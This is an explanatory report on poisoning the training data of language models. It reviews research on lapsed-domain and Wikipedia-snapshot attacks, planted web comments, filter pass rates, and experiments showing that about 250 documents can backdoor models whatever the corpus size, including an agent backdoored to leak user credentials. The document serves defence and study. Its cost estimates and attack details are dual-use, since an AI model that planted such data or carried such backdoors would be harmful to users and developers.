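# Data poisoning and future AI systems: can preventive measures scale?

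## How training data can be poisoned and what developers do to prevent it

Data poisoning means adding or altering examples in a machine-learning system's training data so that the trained system behaves as an attacker wants. The attacker does not need to break into the finished system, because the developer's own training run produces the behavior. The risk has drawn more attention with the rise of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, because developers train them on trillions of words from the web, where anyone can publish.

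Developers can choose their data sources, screen the text, train in ways that limit the influence of any single example, finish training on data they control, and inspect the resulting model. Researchers devised many of these measures for much smaller systems, and it is an open question whether they will still work as models and data sets grow.

### From spam filters to web-scale text

Spam filters were early targets because they learn from mail that attackers send. A Bayesian filter estimates from past spam and legitimate mail how strongly each word suggests spam. In 2004, Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam they used to train and test such a filter. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that really were spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another, because the filter counted ordinary words as signs of spam. *Adversarial Machine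 Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers fed fabricated network traffic to a program that wrote detection signatures for computer worms. The spam experiments are two years older, so the date depends on what counts as an attack.

A few years later, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) showed in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* how much damage a single example could do. A support vector machine is a classifier that draws a boundary between two classes and depends heavily on the examples nearest that boundary. They trained one on 100 images to tell two handwritten digits apart, such as 7 and 1. They then took an image with the wrong label and altered it step by step, each time in the direction that most increased the classifier's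 errors on a separate set of images. In the runs they display, one such image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. They assumed that the attacker knew the learning algorithm and the entire training set, an assumption they called generally unrealistic. Because one image was 1% of the data, the experiment could not show whether the damage depended on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the data.

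In 2017, Gu and colleagues digitally added stickers to stop signs in training images. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the first poisoning of a deep neural network. The classifier trained on these images read plain signs correctly but misread signs with the sticker. A hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue is called a backdoor, and the cue is called its trigger.

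Training sets for language models became too large for people to read, and outsiders became able to add text to them. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) recounts earlier work by Carlini and colleagues, who pointed out that an attacker could buy web addresses that published data sets still listed, or edit widely used sources such as Wikipedia. But Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in one modern corpus (the whole body of data on which a model trains). Most of the rest comes from general web crawls, where an attacker's chances depend on how developers turn a crawl into training data.

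### How developers build a language model

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Most companies keep their training recipes private, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the whole recipe, including the data, for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, so readers can follow the process from start to finish.

Data collection begins with a crawl, in which a program follows links across the web and saves the pages it reaches. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of such pages. Software then strips out menus and page code, removes near-identical copies, and discards pages that fail simple rules on length, language or repetition. A small classifier scores the remaining pages for quality. This process removes a large share of the data. For one source, academic PDFs, Ettinger and colleagues began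 with 238 million documents. Text extraction left 160 million, deduplication 156 million, a filter for personal information 148 million, and a last round of rules 108 million. These steps targeted quality, duplication and privacy, not deliberate poisoning, although any of them might remove a poisoned document by accident.

The developer next decides how much of each source to use. Ettinger and colleagues trained many small models on different mixtures and used the results to predict the best mixture. They also repeated the web pages with the highest quality scores up to seven times and dropped those with the lowest. A planted page that resembles good writing could therefore appear in the training data several times.

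Pretraining, the first and largest training stage, then runs through up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A shorter stage called midtraining follows, with 100 billion tokens chosen to improve the model's mathematics, coding and question answering. More than half of that material is synthetic, meaning other models wrote or rewrote it, and some of it consists of Reddit posts rewritten as questions and answers.

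Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. It usually has three parts: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results on set tasks. Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the post-training data for Olmo 3 at 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining amount.

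Commercial developers disclose less, but their methods look broadly similar. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists public web text, public and private data sets, and text from other models as sources of training data. It includes deduplication and classification among the cleaning methods.

### Who could add data, and at which stage

Three kinds of people could poison training data: outsiders with no connection to the developer, suppliers who sell or give it data, and its own staff.

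| Stage | Outsider | Supplier or contractor | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl and pretraining | Publishes or edits web pages, or takes over a lapsed address | Delivers a tampered data set | Alters stored data, filters or the mixture |
| Midtraining | Posts text or code that the developer later reuses or rewrites | Delivers tampered specialist or synthetic data | Alters the selection or the rewriting |
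| Post-training | Contributes to open collections of conversations | Writes tampered answers or ratings | Alters examples, ratings or the scoring of tasks |

An outsider has the easiest access to training data but the least control over what ends up in it. Graf and colleagues describe a series of conditions that an outsider's attack must meet. The attacker must be able to place text on a page, which depends on the site's owner. The crawler and the extraction software must capture that text, and it must then survive the developer's filters. The product of these probabilities is the inclusion probability, the chance that a planted text ends up in the final training set.

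*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) assumes an outside attacker who knows nothing about the model's design, the clean data or the later training, and whose documents land at random places in the pretraining corpus. It also assumes that post-training data is "usually privately curated and safe".

That assumption is reasonable for some developers and doubtful for others. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, and that an attacker could become one, though they add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about crowdsourced and open-source collections, which are hard to vet. For example, about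 302,000 of Olmo 3's 2.1 million fine-tuning examples come from WildChat, a collection of the public's conversations with a chatbot, according to the breakdown in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). Some private data also comes from outside suppliers. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 confirms the use of non-public data sets from third parties, without naming them.

An insider has the most control and may not need to poison data at all. Fendley and colleagues distinguish data poisoning, in which the victim trains on bad data with their own procedure, from model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training procedure itself. Screening text does not prevent model poisoning.

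### What attackers want

Most research on poisoning language models concerns backdoors. A successful backdoor is hard to notice, because the model does well on ordinary tests and the testers do not know the trigger. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of tests in which the model behaves as the attacker wanted, and check that the model still works normally without the trigger.

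An attacker may instead want to skew the model's answers without using a trigger, so that it favours one company's products, for example, or repeats a false claim to everyone who asks. Users can see the result, but testers will find it only if they ask about that subject, and a slanted answer is harder to classify as a malfunction than a strange one.

The crudest aim is to lower the model's overall quality. Vassilev and colleagues call this availability poisoning and say that ordinary performance measures usually reveal it, because the model gets generally worse. An attacker can also combine aims, for example by adding a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish only after a trigger. This makes the model useless on inputs the attacker chooses without lowering its test scores.

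Fendley and colleagues found that researchers use "stealthiness" both for poison that is hard to detect and for attacks that need to poison only a small fraction of the data, so comparisons between attacks call for some care. The difference matters to defenders because a few conspicuous documents pose a different problem from many inconspicuous ones.

Planted text can also mislead a model that never trained on it. Many systems search a document collection or the web while answering and add what they find to the model's input, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which five planted documents, in a collection of more than 10,000, corrupted over 90% of the targeted answers. Some surveys, among them *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*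 (2026), also call this poisoning, but clean training data does not protect against it, and the remedies differ. An operator can delete a false document from a collection so that it no longer affects later searches. The effects of poisoned training data are stored in the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and Graf and colleagues note that removing those effects may require retraining from scratch.

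### Preventive measures, from source to finished model

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) sorts defences by whether they act before, during or after training. Developers can act at all three stages, and the measures below are described in that order.

A developer can first restrict which sites, suppliers and archive snapshots it accepts, and record where each document came from and who handled it. For data sets that circulate as lists of web addresses, Vassilev and colleagues recommend cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change whenever a file changes. The publisher releases the hashes, and the downloader checks each file against them. This stops an attacker from swapping the content later, but it doesn't help if the page was already poisoned when the publisher made the hash.

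Developers then deduplicate and filter the data. Deduplication removes near-identical copies, so an attacker cannot simply post the same passage thousands of times. Filters discard text that looks like junk, and some methods look specifically for poison by searching for examples that differ statistically from the rest. An early method from the spam literature tested each example in turn and rejected it if adding it made the spam filter less accurate, which is practical for a mailbox but not for billions of documents. Measures that remove, rewrite or down-weight suspicious data before training are called data-level defences. According to Vassilev and colleagues, they work better when the attacker controls a fairly large fraction of the data, so they are less effective against smaller amounts of poison. Filters that check only surface quality can also let nonsense through. *Anti-AI in the Wild*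 (2026) traced a page of randomly assembled text, generated by a tool for trapping web crawlers, into FineWeb, a public pretraining corpus. The corpus's language filter had rated the page as English with a confidence of 0.985. The study concludes that developers need to check whether content is correct or where it came from.

Robust training changes the learning procedure so that a few bad examples have less influence. One approach divides the data into separate parts, trains a model on each and combines their outputs by vote, so a poisoned example can corrupt only one model. Another ignores the examples that the model fits worst. Some voting schemes provide a certified radius, the number of training examples that can provably be changed without altering a given output. These methods increase computation, reduce accuracy or do both.

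Clean post-training means training a model on trusted examples after pretraining. If an outsider can reach only the pretraining data, this later training might overwrite what the model learned from poisoned data. Developers carry out post-training anyway, so the defense, if it works, adds little effort beyond keeping the post-training data clean.

The last measure is a model audit, an inspection of the trained model for hidden behaviour. Auditors can try to reconstruct a trigger by searching for inputs that reliably change the output, or examine the model's internal activity for signs of a backdoor. They can also train a separate classifier to recognise tampered models, but this may require thousands of example models, which is unaffordable when each one costs millions of dollars. Vassilev and colleagues caution that researchers designed most backdoor defences for image classifiers and fixed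 trigger patterns. A trigger in text can be a topic or a style of writing, which leaves no single pattern for an auditor to reconstruct.

### Poison count and poison rate

The poison count is the number of poisoned examples in a corpus, and the poison rate is their share of all training data, usually measured in tokens.

Souly and colleagues used poisoned documents that averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, that is a rate of 420,000 / 260,000,000,000, or about 0.00016%. The same 250 documents make up a very different share of a smaller or larger corpus, and a fixed rate translates into very different numbers of documents:

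| Corpus size | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Documents needed for a rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |
| 5.9 trillion tokens | 0.000007% | about 3.5 million |

Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents could plant one simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters, whatever the size of the corpus. Earlier studies of pretraining generally fixed the poisoned share of the data, often at 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more data, so an attacker who needs a constant share must supply more text for each larger model, until the attack becomes impractical. Larger corpora don't provide that protection if a constant number of documents is enough.

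An attack might need a fixed number of poisoned documents, a fixed fraction of the corpus, or something in between. Suppose the number needed is proportional to N^a, where N is the corpus size. The number is fixed when a = 0, and the fraction is fixed when a = 1. If a were 1/2, a corpus a hundred times larger would require ten times as many poisoned documents.

### What it means for a measure to keep pace

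A preventive measure scales if, as models and datasets grow, an attack that takes the same effort does not become more likely to succeed and the developer can still afford the measure. As the corpus grows, the attacker's effort, the developer's cost, and the chance that an attack succeeds despite the measure may each change.

Graf and colleagues give a formula for how many documents an attacker must try to plant. If each document has probability p of being included in the final corpus, getting n poisoned documents in takes about n / p attempts. With p set at one in a thousand, purely for illustration, an attack that needs 250 documents takes 250,000 attempts whether the corpus holds 260 billion tokens or 5.9 trillion. An attack that needs to poison 0.1% of the corpus takes about 155 million attempts for the smaller corpus and 3.5 billion for the larger.

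The cost of automatic screening grows roughly in proportion to the amount of text, while the computation for training grows faster, because larger corpora usually go with larger models. Automatic screening can therefore become a smaller share of the budget over time, but human review cannot. In a corpus of 100 million documents, a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of clean documents would raise a million false alarms and find at most 250 poisoned documents. In a corpus of a billion, it would raise ten million false alarms and still find at most 250 poisoned documents. The developer can discard everything the classifier flags, which loses 1% of the data at any corpus size, but people cannot read it all.

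A filter that catches nine in ten poisoned documents multiplies the attacker's effort by ten, whatever the size of the corpus. That is probably enough to stop an attacker who already needed hundreds of millions of attempts, but one who needed 250,000 may only have to run the same software for longer.

If an attack's success depends on the poisoned share of the training data, attacks get harder as datasets grow, and even mediocre filters may be enough. If it depends on the number of poisoned documents, larger datasets add no protection, and developers avoid losing ground only if the number an attacker needs (n) does not fall and the chance that a planted document reaches the training set (p) does not rise. Larger models learn from fewer examples, as Souly and colleagues point out, which could lower n. A developer who admits more of the web in search of data may raise p. Sourcing and filtering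 act directly only on p, which researchers can estimate by tracking planted text through a reconstruction of a real pipeline.

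## Measurements of how much planted text reaches a training set

Researchers studying poisoning used to assume that an attacker could alter the training data, and they measured the resulting harm. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could get altered data into a well-known dataset. They found two ways, both of which exploit the delay between when someone checks web content and when a developer downloads it.

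### Lapsed web addresses and Wikipedia snapshots

Many image data sets circulate as lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures from the original sites, sometimes years later. By then some of the domain names have lapsed, and whoever buys one can serve any picture from it. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues looked up the domains in ten such data sets and checked which were for sale. In LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images, lapsed domains hosted 0.71% of the images. About $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of the set, and $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.05%.

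Older datasets were more exposed, but new ones were also vulnerable. On the day COYO-700M was released in August 2022, lapsed domains costing less than $1,000 already hosted 0.1% of its images. Its publisher had spent nearly a year collecting the images, long enough for some domains to lapse.

These purchases matter only if people still download from the lists. Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each data set, logged the requests, and counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned in six months. They also replaced pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. With 1,000 altered images per target, or 0.00025% of the set, the model misclassified the chosen picture for 60% of the targets. They searched two of the data sets for domains that had changed owners and begun to serve different images, and found no malicious domains.

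The second route is Wikipedia. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but developers train on periodic snapshots, which keep any vandalism present when the copying program reaches an article. The program copied articles in a predictable order, so Carlini and colleagues could usually forecast when it would reach a given article to within about half an hour. Using records of how quickly volunteers had undone bad edits, they estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. The researchers made no edits, and they expected account bans and limits on editing speed to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

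### Which fixes publishers adopted

Carlini and colleagues proposed checking cryptographic hashes to defend against the first attack, and Vassilev and colleagues recommend the same check. Six data sets now come with hashes of their images, and the most popular download tool has an option to check them. Three data sets that appeared after Carlini and colleagues first released their paper still had no hashes.

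Hash checks also reject images that nobody has tampered with, which may explain the reluctance to use them. Sites often resize or re-encode their images, and this changes the hash just as tampering would. Of 2.9 million images still online from a 2018 collection, only 1.1 million matched their original files. A developer who enforced the check would lose most of these images to prevent an attack that nobody had yet seen in use.

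Publishers can also use hashes to remove files after someone has identified them as harmful. LAION (2024), the organisation behind LAION-400M, used lists of link and image hashes from child-protection groups to remove links to suspected abuse images from its largest collection. The cleaned version pairs each web address with a hash of the image file, according to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*.

For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying articles in random order or delaying each snapshot so that it includes volunteer moderators' corrections. They calculated that lengthening the delay from five minutes to one day would raise the share of bad edits that moderators catch from 50% to 90%. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness when Carlini and colleagues told them about it, but the paper does not report any change to the snapshots.

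All these fixes rely on a trusted original or a trusted moderator. Common Crawl has neither, as Carlini and colleagues point out, and there is no limit to how much legitimate web pages can change. For general web text, the useful measurement is therefore how often planted text reaches the training set.

### The inclusion probability of a planted comment

Graf and colleagues measured this for an attacker who uses software to post comments under other people's articles and blog posts. They multiplied three probabilities:

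inclusion probability = P(page is open to outside text) × P(text is captured, if the page is open) × P(text is not filtered out, if captured)

For the first term, they scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl archive and found code for comment systems on 3.4% of them.

To measure the second, they simulated the attack, because posting on live sites could have harmed the sites' owners. They replaced a real comment in the saved copy of each page with a planted question and answer, about 37.5 words long on average. They then ran the text extraction program used for Dolma 3, the corpus behind the Olmo 3 models, and it kept the planted text in 71.9% of cases. In a separate check, they posted comments to websites on their own machines and confirmed that the comments appear in the page code a crawler saves.

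The third term is the share of pages that pass Dolma 3's filters. Rules on length, symbols, repetition and blocked addresses kept 28.8% of the pages. A check for English kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of the remainder, so 5.5% of the pages passed all three stages (0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471). Deduplication did not affect survival.

The resulting probability is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker who commented on every available page in Common Crawl would still reach about twice as many documents as Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3.

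The filters removed most of the affected pages, but not because of the poison. With the original comments in place, 7.2% of the pages passed, which Graf and colleagues do not consider significantly different from the rate with planted comments. The filters score whole pages, and a comment is usually a small part of a page. This may also be why survival did not clearly improve when the researchers had a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds.

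### How many attempts an attacker needs

An attacker who needs 250 poisoned documents, the threshold from Souly and colleagues, must try 250 / 0.0013, or roughly 190,000, pages.

That figure counts pages chosen at random, and nearly all have no comment section. Software that skips those pages would need to post only about 250 / (0.719 × 0.055) = 6,300 comments. But finding places to post may be harder than the 3.4% suggests. In a larger count of about 373,000 pages with comments, Graf and colleagues found that only 23% accepted posts from people without an account. An attacker restricted to those pages would have to search about 820,000 random pages to place 6,300 comments. Spam protection on the sites' own servers, which saved pages don't show, would raise the number further.

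The 250-document threshold may also be too low for this kind of attack. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, whereas 250 planted comments total fewer than 10,000 words, scattered through other people's writing. The calculation shows that 250 poisoned pages can get into a training set, but not that they would have the same effect as those documents.

If the developer made the filters ten times stricter, so that 0.55% of captured pages passed instead of 5.5%, the inclusion probability would fall to 0.013%, and the attacker would need about 1.9 million random pages or 63,000 comments. Graf and colleagues judge that automated commenting can cover between 100,000 and a million pages, so the attack would be out of range, though not by far. But the filters do not distinguish poisoned pages from clean ones, so tightening them would also remove about nine tenths of the clean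 pages with comments.

Graf and colleagues suggest a more selective measure, which is to strip comments before extraction. This would bring the second term close to zero for this attack while discarding much less useful text. It would not help with forums such as Reddit, where users write all of the text and developers want to train on it.

### Advertisements and rewritten text

Anyone can buy advertising space on thousands of sites through an automated exchange, but for this route the second term is effectively zero, however much the attacker spends. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Almost 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl's crawler does not run them. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser,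 most advertisements appeared, but inside sealed frames whose contents do not become part of the page's text.

Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages into cleaner prose before training, so the fraction of poison that survives rephrasing is a fourth term in the product. Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of poison in pages that had already passed the filters and asked a small commercial model, GPT-4o mini, to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Gibberish survived in 1.2% of the documents, word-for-word repetition in 1.0%, and claims that one company's product was better than another's in 65.3%.

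In the fourth test, the poison paired a trigger with an answer to a harmful request. The harmful content survived rewriting in 70.0% of documents, but the trigger survived in only 6.7%. Rewriting therefore seems to defend fairly well against backdoors with odd-looking triggers but poorly against ordinary false statements, which a careful paraphrase is supposed to preserve. Some newer rewriters may preserve such statements even better. *ReScraper* (2026) describes one, RePro, whose developers rewarded it during training for staying faithful to the source page.

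The table applies the rates that Graf and colleagues measured to an attacker who needs 250 poisoned documents.

| Pipeline | Inclusion probability | Random pages tried | Comments posted |
|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 0.13% | 190,000 | 6,300 |
| Filters ten times stricter | 0.013% | 1.9 million | 63,000 |
| All text rewritten, planted claim | 0.09% | 280,000 | 9,700 |
| All text rewritten, planted gibberish | 0.0016% | 15 million | 530,000 |

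### How far the estimate applies to other developers

Graf and colleagues used one public pipeline to stand in for the private ones at large companies, whose crawlers and filters may differ. They also sampled only pages that Common Crawl had already saved, so the 0.13% does not account for the chance that a crawler visits the page after the attacker posts the comment and before a moderator deletes it.

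Such simulations have had one small check against real data. The page of machine-generated nonsense that *Anti-AI in the Wild* traced into FineWeb came from a site that Common Crawl captured 53 times in 2025. The researchers searched the parts of FineWeb built from two of the crawls, which held 36 of those captures, and found one page. Their reconstruction of FineWeb's filters had passed 3.0% of the site's archived pages, so they would expect about one of the 36 captures to get through. A single page is weak evidence, but it suggests that reconstructed pipelines give figures of about the right size.

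The same study ran text from a service that generates deliberately false documentation through the published filters of three corpora. DCLM's filters passed 0.1% of it, FineWeb's 13.0% and C4's 50.8%. Someone who owns a website can plant text without finding an open comment section. If a crawler saved the pages, the owner would need to publish about 500 for 250 to pass C4's filters, and about 250,000 for 250 to pass DCLM's. DCLM's filters also rejected almost 99% of a sample that FineWeb had already accepted, so their low pass rate does not reflect an ability to detect falsehoods.

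How much planted text gets through also depends on the program that extracts text from web pages. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, ran the same pages through three common extraction programs and then through identical filters. Of the pages that survived with at least one program, only 39% survived with more than one. Extraction methods are also changing. *AICC* (2025) describes a corpus of 7.3 trillion tokens for which a small language model, instead of fixed rules, identified each page's main content. The 71.9% capture rate is for one rule-based program, and a model could treat comments quite differently.

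Li and colleagues point out that the largest training runs may be approaching the limits of the text available online. They combined the output of all three programs, loosened the quality threshold for two of them, and obtained 71% more text with no loss on standard tests. Developers who are short of data therefore have good commercial reasons to do the same. If planted comments benefited as much as other text, the inclusion probability would rise to about 0.23%, and the attacker would need about 110,000 random pages instead of 190,000, which is a modest reduction.

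### Licensed data, crawler blocking and provenance records

Licensed text, such as a publisher's archive without reader comments, should bring the first term close to zero for outsiders, but the developer then has to trust the supplier. Licensing helps less if the developer adds the archive to a web crawl, because the planted pages are still in the crawl. The archive then lowers the poison rate but not the poison count.

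Crawler blocking changes which pages are available to collect. Site owners can use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers to stay away, although compliance is voluntary. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 4,079 reputable news sites and misinformation sites. Among those with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites had been 23% in September 2023. As more reputable sites block crawlers, sites with looser standards make up more of the news that crawlers can still collect, which could raise the share of pages open to planted text.

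The effect across the web is probably small so far. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million sites in five European countries in October 2026 and found that between 0.70% and 3.82% opted out of AI training. Many owners of the sites that opted out had not made that choice themselves. On the Czech list, default settings at hosting and shop platforms accounted for 78% of the opt-outs, so a few companies could quickly change the opt-out rate.

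Lawenda's data also give a rough idea of the term that Graf and colleagues could not measure. Domain lists drawn mostly from three months of Common Crawl covered 13% to 31% of registered domains, depending on the country. Common Crawl might therefore take some time to visit a new website set up to spread poison, or might never visit it. An attacker who posts comments can avoid much of this uncertainty by choosing sites that already appear in Common Crawl's public index.

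When a site blocks crawlers, the block normally affects only future crawls. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) notes that Common Crawl respects a site's wishes at the time of the visit, so its archive still holds older copies of sites that now refuse crawlers. The developers of *Apertus* (2025), an open language model, applied current robots.txt files to all of their web data from 2013 to 2024 and deleted whatever the owners now block. They did this to respect owners' consent, and it would not remove an attacker's own site, which would allow crawlers. But a developer who had recorded where each document came from could use the same procedure to remove a poisoned source from a decade of saved text.

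A crawl's records of addresses are more useful than fingerprints of the text when the poison keeps changing. Common Crawl saved 14 pages from the false-documentation service in the first half of 2026, and all 14 were different, so a hash of one would not have identified the others. *Anti-AI in the Wild* found them by searching the crawl's records for addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit. A covert attacker would have no reason to disclose such addresses.

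Without such disclosures, developers would have to judge sources by their history. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages that accept anonymous posts, and comparing successive copies of a page to see which passages users have added. Sharing that information between sites, archives and developers is harder. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* that provenance systems need more coordination between institutions than current governance provides.

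## Training experiments on how much poison a model needs

The estimate that a comment spammer must try about 190,000 pages depends on Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 poisoned documents. Earlier pretraining experiments had poisoned a fixed share of the training data instead of a fixed number of documents. In 2024, for example, Yiming Zhang and colleagues trained models of every size on the same number of tokens, so their results could not show whether a larger corpus would weaken the attack.

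Research on fine-tuning had focused on model size. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports that one attack needed at least 100 poisoned examples. Under another attack, a model with 3 billion parameters misclassified texts more than twice as often as one with 770 million. For *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), Bowen, Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples of which up to 2% were harmful. Larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour faster, but the Gemma 2 models showed the opposite trend. The evidence on backdoors was inconclusive.

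Every dataset in that study had 5,000 examples, so 100 poisoned examples were always 2% of the data. The results are therefore consistent with an attack needing either a fixed number of poisoned examples or a fixed share of the data. But they suggest why larger datasets might offer little protection. If larger models learn more from each poisoned example, that could offset the dilution from the extra clean text.

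### Pretraining with a fixed number of poisoned documents

Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of a given amount of computation, so the smallest trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data.

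In these runs the model and its corpus grow together, so the effects of model size and dilution could cancel out. To separate them, the researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of data. They trained each of the eight resulting combinations of model and corpus with three poison counts and three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger, a fairly harmless behaviour that researchers can measure during pretraining. They can't do this for a backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests, because a model learns to refuse such requests only in post-training.

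They measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when a text consists of tokens that the model considers unlikely:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p_t)

Here T is the number of tokens and p_t is the probability the model gave to token t. Choosing among 50 equally likely tokens gives a perplexity of 50. The researchers had each model continue 300 text excerpts with and without the trigger. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text was noticeably worse.

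The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250 or 500. In the successful attacks, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 600-million- and 2-billion-parameter models learned the backdoor after about the same number of poisoned documents whether they trained on half the usual amount of data, the usual amount or twice the usual amount. This is the most direct evidence against dilution, although it covers only a fourfold range of training data.

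Across the four sizes, the corpus grew about 22-fold, but the smallest and largest models both needed between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, a ratio of at most 2.5. If the attack needed a fixed share of the data, the largest model would have needed about 22 times as many as the smallest. In the formula N^a for the number needed, a was therefore at most about 0.3 in these experiments and may have been zero. If the same trend continued, an attack on a corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens would take only about 640 documents, even with a at 0.3.

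The threshold might even fall as models grow. In Anthropic's published training curves, the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters began to produce gibberish after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and the model with 600 million parameters did so only after about 150 to 250. No runs used between 100 and 250 poisoned documents in total, so the experiment could have missed a modest decline in the threshold. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation for why the number of poisoned documents needed does not grow with the corpus.

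### How spacing affects the count

In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed pretraining a partly trained public model, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, on data with a different backdoor. This one was meant to make the model switch from English to German after the trigger. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

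The attack's success also depended on how concentrated the poisoned examples were within batches, the groups of examples that a model processes together before each update of its parameters. When poisoned examples made up half of a batch instead of a tenth, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of updates that include poison, so additional poisoned examples in the same update add less.

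They also tested whether earlier clean training makes a model harder to poison. They took versions of Pythia from 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches into its original training and trained each on batches made up entirely of poison. All three learned the backdoor after about four batches, even though the last had seen four times as much clean data as the first. Four batches contain about 4,100 examples, far more than the 250 documents that were enough for the gibberish backdoor. This fits the idea that concentrated poison is inefficient, though the comparison is loose because the two backdoors teach different behaviours.

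### Thresholds in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues next fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model that already refused harmful requests, to comply when a trigger was present. They mixed the poison with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples, and the amount of clean data made very little difference. A formula they fitted to the results gives the size of that difference:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

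where n is the number of training examples and k the number of poisoned ones. According to this formula, 80% success takes about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. That corresponds to a value for a of about 0.02. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same points, so this one is a poor guide to much larger data sets.

The researchers repeated the German-switching attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The attack's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples in training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. The developer's training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. A sixteenfold increase in the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, reduced the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

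Poisoned examples worked best when spread evenly through fine-tuning. When they all came at the end, 100 or more worked if the learning rate stayed constant, but they failed if the rate had fallen to almost zero by then. Poisoned examples placed entirely at the beginning mostly failed.

Other researchers have found similar patterns. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples for training sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and for models of 1 and 8 billion parameters. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) extends the result to reinforcement learning, where a backdoor that weakened a model's safeguards worked about equally well in training sets of different sizes as long as the number of poisoned examples stayed the same.

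A more complicated behaviour took far more examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter agent, a model that carries out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. The backdoor made it add a command that leaked the user's credentials once the system date reached a certain year. Across 161 training runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked in at least 90% of tests.

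No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even where poison made up almost half of the data. Runs with about 1,000 or more often did. Even with 2,000 poisoned examples and the same clean data, success ranged from 23% to 99.7% across four runs that differed only in random seed.

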